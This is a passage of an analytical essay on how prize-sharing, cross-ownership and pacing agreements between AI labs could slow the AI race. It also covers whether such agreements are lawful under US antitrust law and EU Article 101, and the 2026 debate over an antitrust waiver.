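| The first owns 10% of the second | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| The first owns 24% of the second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Each gives the other 10% of its profit after research costs | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Each gives the other 10% of the prize if it wins | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| The second gives the first 20% of the prize if it wins | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

A one-way stake of 10% delays the discovery by about a week. The second laboratory slows very slightly, only because its rival has become less of a threat. Even a stake as large as Microsoft's in OpenAI adds less than three weeks. If each laboratory promises the other 10% of the prize, that delays the discovery by nearly two months.

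Exchanging shares has less effect than exchanging parts of the prize because shareholders also bear part of the costs. A laboratory that has promised its rival a tenth of the prize still pays for all of its own research, so it has a clear reason to do less. If it has instead given away a tenth of its profit, its rival in effect pays a tenth of its research costs. Sharing profits is therefore a weaker remedy, but it can't slow the laboratories too much as long as neither gives away more than half. If each gives away exactly half, both choose the joint optimum, whereas splitting only the prize equally would make them slower than that.

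These figures are only illustrations. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, and Google's stake in Anthropic pays nothing if OpenAI wins. Google and Amazon, which have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, also bought much of their stakes with money that the company could spend on research. The example leaves out any speedup from that money, which could easily outweigh a delay of a week or two.

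### Investors without votes, and suppliers with contracts

Google's and Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. So Google can't use its shares to make Anthropic slow down. It can only slow its own research, which it may want to do because it still gets part of Anthropic's winnings.

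Anthropic has its own reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read an earlier version of the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve itself. Google's and Amazon's ownership stakes do not make losing to rivals less harmful to Anthropic.

Google and Amazon, which both own shares in Anthropic, also sell it computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses everything it pays for. Those minimum payments don't depend on who wins the race, so long as Anthropic can afford them. But a supplier earns more if its customer needs more computing power than the minimum, and a lab that trains its models faster usually needs more. Supplying Anthropic can therefore give Google a reason to want Anthropic to speed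 up, even though owning shares in Anthropic gives Google less reason to speed up its own work.

Investment terms can also give a lab a reason to sell better models sooner, for example by tying funding to revenue targets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on such targets.

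Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI comes closer to sharing the prize. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the figure. A payment based on revenue reduces what OpenAI gains from success without reducing its costs, so it weakens both companies' incentives, as in the last row of the table. But an April 2026 agreement caps the total payments and ends them in 2030. If the largest profits from AI come after the payments end or reach the cap, OpenAI will keep the share that would have gone to Microsoft.

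Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Microsoft did not disclose how much of this was its share of OpenAI's revenue and how much was payment for cloud services. The split matters because revenue sharing makes OpenAI less eager to win, while cloud payments give Microsoft more to gain from OpenAI's growth.

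### What a contract between labs would have to settle

Labs that wanted to share the prize deliberately would first have to define it. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be precise enough for a statement of purpose, but a lab that would owe its rivals billions of dollars for building such a system would have a strong incentive to dispute whether it had met the "most" threshold. The labs could avoid this dispute by sharing profits above an agreed level, as in the Windfall Clause, because they would not have to define AGI.

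Profits from AI are hard to measure when AI is only part of a company's business. Google can add AI to its search engine and earn more from advertising without charging for the model. Companies that also trade with each other could reverse a payment through their other contracts. If Google owed Anthropic $12 billion under a sharing agreement, it could recover the full amount by raising the price of its $121.3 billion supply contract with Anthropic by 10%, unless the contract fixed the price. A prize-sharing agreement would therefore need an auditor with access to the members' dealings with one another.

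Exchanging shares would avoid some of these problems. Investors would value the prize continuously, and the shares would gain value as a lab moved closer to winning, so nobody would have to decide when the race was over. But Google's AI lab has no shares of its own, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, would also give a rival part of the income from advertising and Alphabet's other businesses. The participating labs would have to promise not to sell each other's shares or bet against them, because a lab that got rid of its stake in a rival would again have the full incentive to win.

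A contract would also need rules on who may join. A weak lab has the most to gain from a loser's share, and a lab with no chance of winning would join only to collect it. The members could require a minimum level of research or pay smaller shares to weaker labs, but a minimum would force some labs to do more research than they wanted, which would work against the agreement's purpose of slowing them down. The members would also need to prevent a lab from leaving once it had moved ahead, because if the winner could withdraw, there would be no prize to share.

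Labs that share only money don't need to monitor or limit each other's research budgets, but they need to know when one of them has won. A lab might keep a powerful model to itself and use it to speed up its own research or earn money in a business the contract didn't cover. If the labs also agreed to limit their speed, they would have to check how much computing power each was using for research.

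Some of the companies can already see part of a rival's chip use because they supply its cloud computing. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers may learn things about its operations that help them compete. A supplier that knows how many chips a customer uses could help enforce a limit, but Anthropic would hardly want Google to be its inspector. Google also runs its own models on its own chips, where no rival can count them.

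Outside evaluators working inside every lab would be more even-handed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept such evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The evaluators could confirm that a lab was keeping an agreement without revealing how its models work. The labs would still have to decide how much the evaluators may tell competitors, because learning that one lab has fallen behind could help the others keep their promises or tempt them to pull further ahead.

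## 2021 to 2026: whether AI labs may lawfully share the prize or slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty both apply to agreements, so a lab that slows down on its own faces little legal risk under either. But most of the arrangements that would slow the AI race require competitors to agree, and evaluators who can confirm that every lab is keeping a promise to slow down can also testify that the labs made one. The law on such agreements comes mainly from older industries, and only a few lawyers have tried to apply it to AI.

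### OpenAI's promise under European law

Hua and Belfield tested fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies against Article 101. They thought companies could avoid serious problems with any of them through careful design. They also expected Article 101 to cover deals between American labs, because the market for AI is global.

Hua and Belfield gave the most attention to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. OpenAI made this promise alone, so it falls outside Article 101, but it could become a problem if other labs copy it. The European Commission can treat a series of public announcements as an agreement if they make competitors more certain of each other's plans. In a 2016 case, it took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken Article 101 by announcing future price increases, although it had no evidence of direct contact between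 them. A company may adapt to what its rivals do but may not seek an understanding with them, so Hua and Belfield advised OpenAI not to contact other labs to persuade them to adopt the promise. A company can break Article 101 by agreeing to be bound, even if it never has to carry out the agreement.

If its promise were triggered, OpenAI could keep it by slowing its own research or moving its staff to safety work. That would be lawful if OpenAI truly made the decision on its own. Joining the leader's project would be riskier, because the leader would probably have a strong market position and the purpose of the cooperation would be to slow innovation. The partners might well exceed the market-share limit for the block exemption. To reduce the risk, Hua and Belfield suggested that the labs start cooperating early and that the helper work on safety instead of closing down. They also wanted enough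 labs to join to reduce racing, but not so many that competition disappeared.

An agreement is easier to defend when it faces competition from laboratories outside it, but as the running-cost example showed, even one laboratory staying out removes most of the slowdown.

The Windfall Clause, under which labs would give away part of any enormous profits, can also raise antitrust concerns as soon as companies agree to be bound, long before any windfall. A pledge by one company is not an agreement between competitors, but if several labs negotiated a common pledge, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to make winning less attractive. A donation to the public would still be easier to defend than a payment to a rival. Hua and Belfield recommended that companies start immediately with more ordinary ways of building trust, such as outside monitoring, information exchange and common standards.

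### Three ways to pause

American lawyers have concentrated on agreements to pause work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such pauses alongside joint testing, reports of accidents and shared computing power. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines them in more detail, using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, evaluators test each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

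The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to each other. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. But if the labs promise each other to stop, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output and hold it illegal per se.

In an intermediate version of the scheme, each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but not legally safe. One lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market, and each lab would know that the others had accepted the same terms.

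The main difficulty is that the same features would make a pause credible and help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Labs are more likely to trust a pause with firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each of these leaves evidence of what the labs agreed. A vaguer arrangement would be safer in court, but it would give a lab little reason to believe its rivals had stopped. In 2023, no lab paused large training runs after tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to do so for six months.

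In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can match each other's pace without a contract by watching and responding to each other, which antitrust law permits. But when the hazard is moderate, this works only if each firm expects the other to slow down. Talking is the obvious way to create that expectation, but a plaintiff could use the conversation as evidence of an agreement.

### Testing models together

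Joint safety research is the easiest arrangement to defend. If several labs tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and shared the results, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The 1984 and 1993 Acts guarantee that standard for such work under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. They would also limit the damages if the labs notified the government in time.

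The labs' best argument would be that customers get safer products sooner and every lab remains free to compete. The Acts would not protect the labs if they also exchanged prices or launch dates when the testing didn't require it, or promised to keep a model off the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, since a developer can still change them, but it would show each lab what its rival was about to launch. An outside evaluator could avoid much of this problem by running the tests and passing on only the safety findings.

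As Gan's model suggested, this kind of cooperation does little to slow a race, which is partly why it is lawful.

### Building a model together

Courts would also apply the rule of reason to a joint venture to build a frontier model, but they would examine it more closely. Suppose two leading labs formed a company to train their next model, and each then sold it separately. The court would have to consider competition in research as well as in finished products, and few labs can do comparable work. The partners might also need approval under merger law.

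The labs' strongest defence would be that the venture avoids duplicate spending on similar models and might fund a larger project that neither could afford alone. They would need to show that some of this benefit would reach customers. Documents describing the venture as a way to slow AI down would be among the plaintiff's best evidence.

The Acts would protect the joint research but not any promise by the labs to close their own model programmes. They could still defend the promise as an ancillary restraint if nobody would finance the venture without it. The European block exemption would allow the promise while the project lasts, but the leading labs may be too large to qualify.

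### A contract to share the winnings

The labs' strongest defence of a profit-sharing contract is that it does not directly restrict anyone's research. Each lab may still spend as much as it likes and release its models whenever it wants. Lawyers have written very little about such contracts between AI labs, so one has to infer the likely result from older cases in which competitors pooled money.

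The least favourable precedent concerns two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, which kept separate newsrooms but ran their businesses together and divided the profits at a fixed ratio. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that this pooling reduced their incentive to compete and violated the Sherman Act. The newspapers had also set prices jointly and agreed not to enter competing businesses nearby, so the case doesn't settle how a court should treat profit-sharing on its own.

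A more helpful case involved four supermarket chains in southern California that were expecting a strike in 2003. They agreed that any chain that gained more than its usual share of their combined sales during the strike would pay the others 15% of the extra revenue. The state sued. In *California v. Safeway* (2011), a federal appeals court refused to condemn the agreement without a full inquiry into its effects. The agreement was temporary, and the chains still had competitors outside it. The decision is particularly relevant because the same court hears appeals from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

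A contract between the leading AI labs would last longer than a strike and cover more of its market, so the supermarket case doesn't guarantee that a court would apply the rule of reason. A small payment to the loser would have a better chance than an equal division of all profits from AI, provided the labs still set prices and did research independently.

Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have trouble showing that customers benefit. Suppose the two laboratories in the earlier example agree to give the loser 15% of the prize. The discovery then comes about three months later than it would have without the agreement, and their combined profit rises from 0.608 to 0.678. If the discovery is also worth 1 to customers, the delay reduces the present value of their benefit by about 0.022. The laboratories and customers together are better off, but the laboratories get the whole gain.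 American courts would be reluctant to accept sellers' savings as a justification for a loss to customers, and Article 101(3) requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

If the labs defended the delay as making the discovery safer, they would be arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which the Supreme Court refused to consider in *Professional Engineers*. They would also have to argue that the contract slows research, so any evidence that it did would help the plaintiff.

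The 1984 and 1993 Acts would help little unless the labs shared the income from a genuine joint venture, and even then the Acts would probably not cover a payment that extended to their separate products. OpenAI's reported revenue payments to Microsoft are easier to defend because they are part of a larger deal that also includes investment and computing power.

Legal doubt would also weaken the contract. A court might refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, so the winner could keep the whole prize and argue that it never owed its rivals a share. Labs that foresaw this would have less reason to slow down.

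### An agreement on pace

A pacing agreement is the most likely of the four to be per se illegal, because competitors would be promising to delay better products. The 1984 and 1993 Acts would not protect it, since their protection does not cover agreements that limit output or the partners' other research.

The labs' best defence would be to tie the restriction to a useful joint project. They could run a joint testing programme and agree not to release a model that failed until they had fixed the fault. They might argue that this restriction is ancillary to the programme, because testing would be pointless if a lab could ignore the result. It seems easier to defend than a general limit on computing power or the speed of research, because it applies only to models with a known problem.

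Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results, since AI could harm people who have never bought or sold it. He still doubts that a court would accept safety as a justification. A lab's lawyers also have to consider the cost of years of litigation, as well as the chance of winning.

In Europe, labs could cite the Commission's approval of the washing-machine agreement, but they would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would make AI safe enough.

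### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that the limits needed government support because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

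He asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported versions of the idea within hours. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about what Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This went further than the waiver, which would not necessarily allow labs to adopt the limits they discussed.

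The "moat-digging" phrase came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development together. The combination could protect established labs, because regulation would make it more expensive for new companies to enter the market and an antitrust exemption would let existing ones compete less with each other.

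Others shared his suspicion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest AI companies. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) covers the same dispute and includes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

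The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questioned the independence of the evaluators, saying that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Rivals might hesitate to let an auditor with such a contract decide when they must stop, even though the size of the fee doesn't prove bias.

The economic models partly support these critics. Labs in a close race can raise their combined profits by slowing down together whether or not AI is dangerous, so their enthusiasm for a waiver is poor evidence that the public needs one, and equally poor evidence that the danger is invented.

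### Whether existing law is enough

Several current and former officials thought the labs needed no exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. He added that companies could make safe products without coordinating. Stanley Woodward, then the division's head, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

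Woodward also referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. According to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The officials and the labs may therefore disagree less about safety research than their statements suggest. Kanter's answer covers joint testing well, and Miller also thinks existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. But Amodei was asking to discuss limits on progress, and a reassurance about testing doesn't settle whether that is lawful.

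According to Felstead, several respondents to the agencies' 2026 inquiry into new guidelines had already asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI labs. He wanted the guidelines to go further and explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

### The request becomes evidence

Six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Musk's AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow how fast they improve competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

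The plaintiffs' complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It contains no secret emails or minutes. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

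This resembles the risk that Hua and Belfield saw in public promises, though American courts usually require more than parallel statements to find an agreement. Cooperation on safety testing would be lawful, so the plaintiffs have to show that the companies also agreed to slow down. Even a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence to such an agreement.

Later events make it harder to argue that every defendant slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks and hold back general releases of new frontier models, but Amodei presented these as the company's own decisions. The plaintiffs would also have to show how the alleged agreement harmed them, perhaps by proving that without it they would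 have had a better model for the same price.

States can sue too, and a friendly administration in Washington can't stop them. California, which brought the supermarket case, already had a law against anticompetitive agreements. It has now passed one against monopolization, which takes effect in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The new law is less relevant to a pacing agreement, but the state could also use it against a lab that gains or protects a monopoly through such an agreement.

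### What the White House Accord permits

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September did not grant the waiver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the Accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Each company can introduce internal controls and admit an auditor without promising its competitors anything, so complying with the Accord doesn't require a pacing agreement.

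The Accord could help a lab explain why it had hired an evaluator, but it would not protect labs that used the evaluator to coordinate their release dates. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to raise prices did not give the companies immunity. A president can influence whether the Justice Department sues, but he cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing an agreement with them.

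### Permission to slow down, or an order

The labs could seek more certainty from the Justice Department, from both antitrust agencies or from Congress.

| Measure | Effect on a pacing agreement | Who could still challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue over one proposed plan | States, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities |
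| New guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC explain how they would judge such plans | States, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities |
| Statutory exemption | Congress makes some agreements lawful | Foreign authorities, and states unless Congress overrides their laws |
| Legal duty to stop | Labs obey an order or a rule and need no agreement | Mainly foreign authorities, if the labs go beyond what the law requires |

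A business review letter would suit a specific plan for joint testing, but it could not approve talks that have already taken place, because the procedure covers only proposed conduct. The letter would also depend on officials who may soon leave. In July 2026, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run the Antitrust Division, which has lacked a permanent head since February.

Guidelines would help more labs at once. Ferguson's remark about moats doesn't rule them out, because he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024. New ones could describe safe ways to exchange test results, and perhaps when the agencies would not treat a pause as per se illegal. But they would not bind courts, so a lab could follow them and still lose a private suit.

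Congress could provide firmer protection. Felstead suggests amending the 1984 Act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, provided that they are transparent, temporary and open to review. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff supported a narrow exemption for AI labs that share threat information, according to Mills. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption that covered only threat information would not change the law on pacing or profit-sharing.

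Even a broad exemption would only permit labs to agree. They would still have to negotiate terms, and a lab that refused would gain from its rivals' restraint. A legal duty avoids this problem within the country that imposes it. Felstead considers it the cleanest answer, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. In his September essay, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, because it would cover companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

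The labs may campaign for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint lobbying, even for legislation that would reduce competition. But that ruling wouldn't protect an agreement among the labs to observe the proposed limit before Congress passed it.

One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Senators have discussed requiring companies to take reasonable care and giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe releases. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators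 weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a more specific limit. Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. He wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend that period. Such a law would apply to rivals that Anthropic cannot persuade, and the labs would not need to share their plans with each other.

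It would still depend on a regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had paid too little attention to how the public would control officials with the power to stop AI. He also feared that large labs would write rules that only they could afford to follow.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made a related complaint about the threshold at which the rules would apply. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic was lobbying to set it at 10²⁵ calculations used in training. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks argued that such a low threshold would burden small companies, including some that only adapt models others have trained. His objection is to the proposed law, not the waiver, and raising the threshold would address much of it.

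A legal limit, like any other cap, would also leave each lab tempted to evade it. Labs that wanted to reduce that temptation by sharing profits might need Congress to approve the sharing as well. Congress did something similar in 1970, a year after the Supreme Court ruled against the Tucson newspapers. That year's act exempted some joint newspaper businesses from antitrust law, on condition that their newsrooms remained independent.
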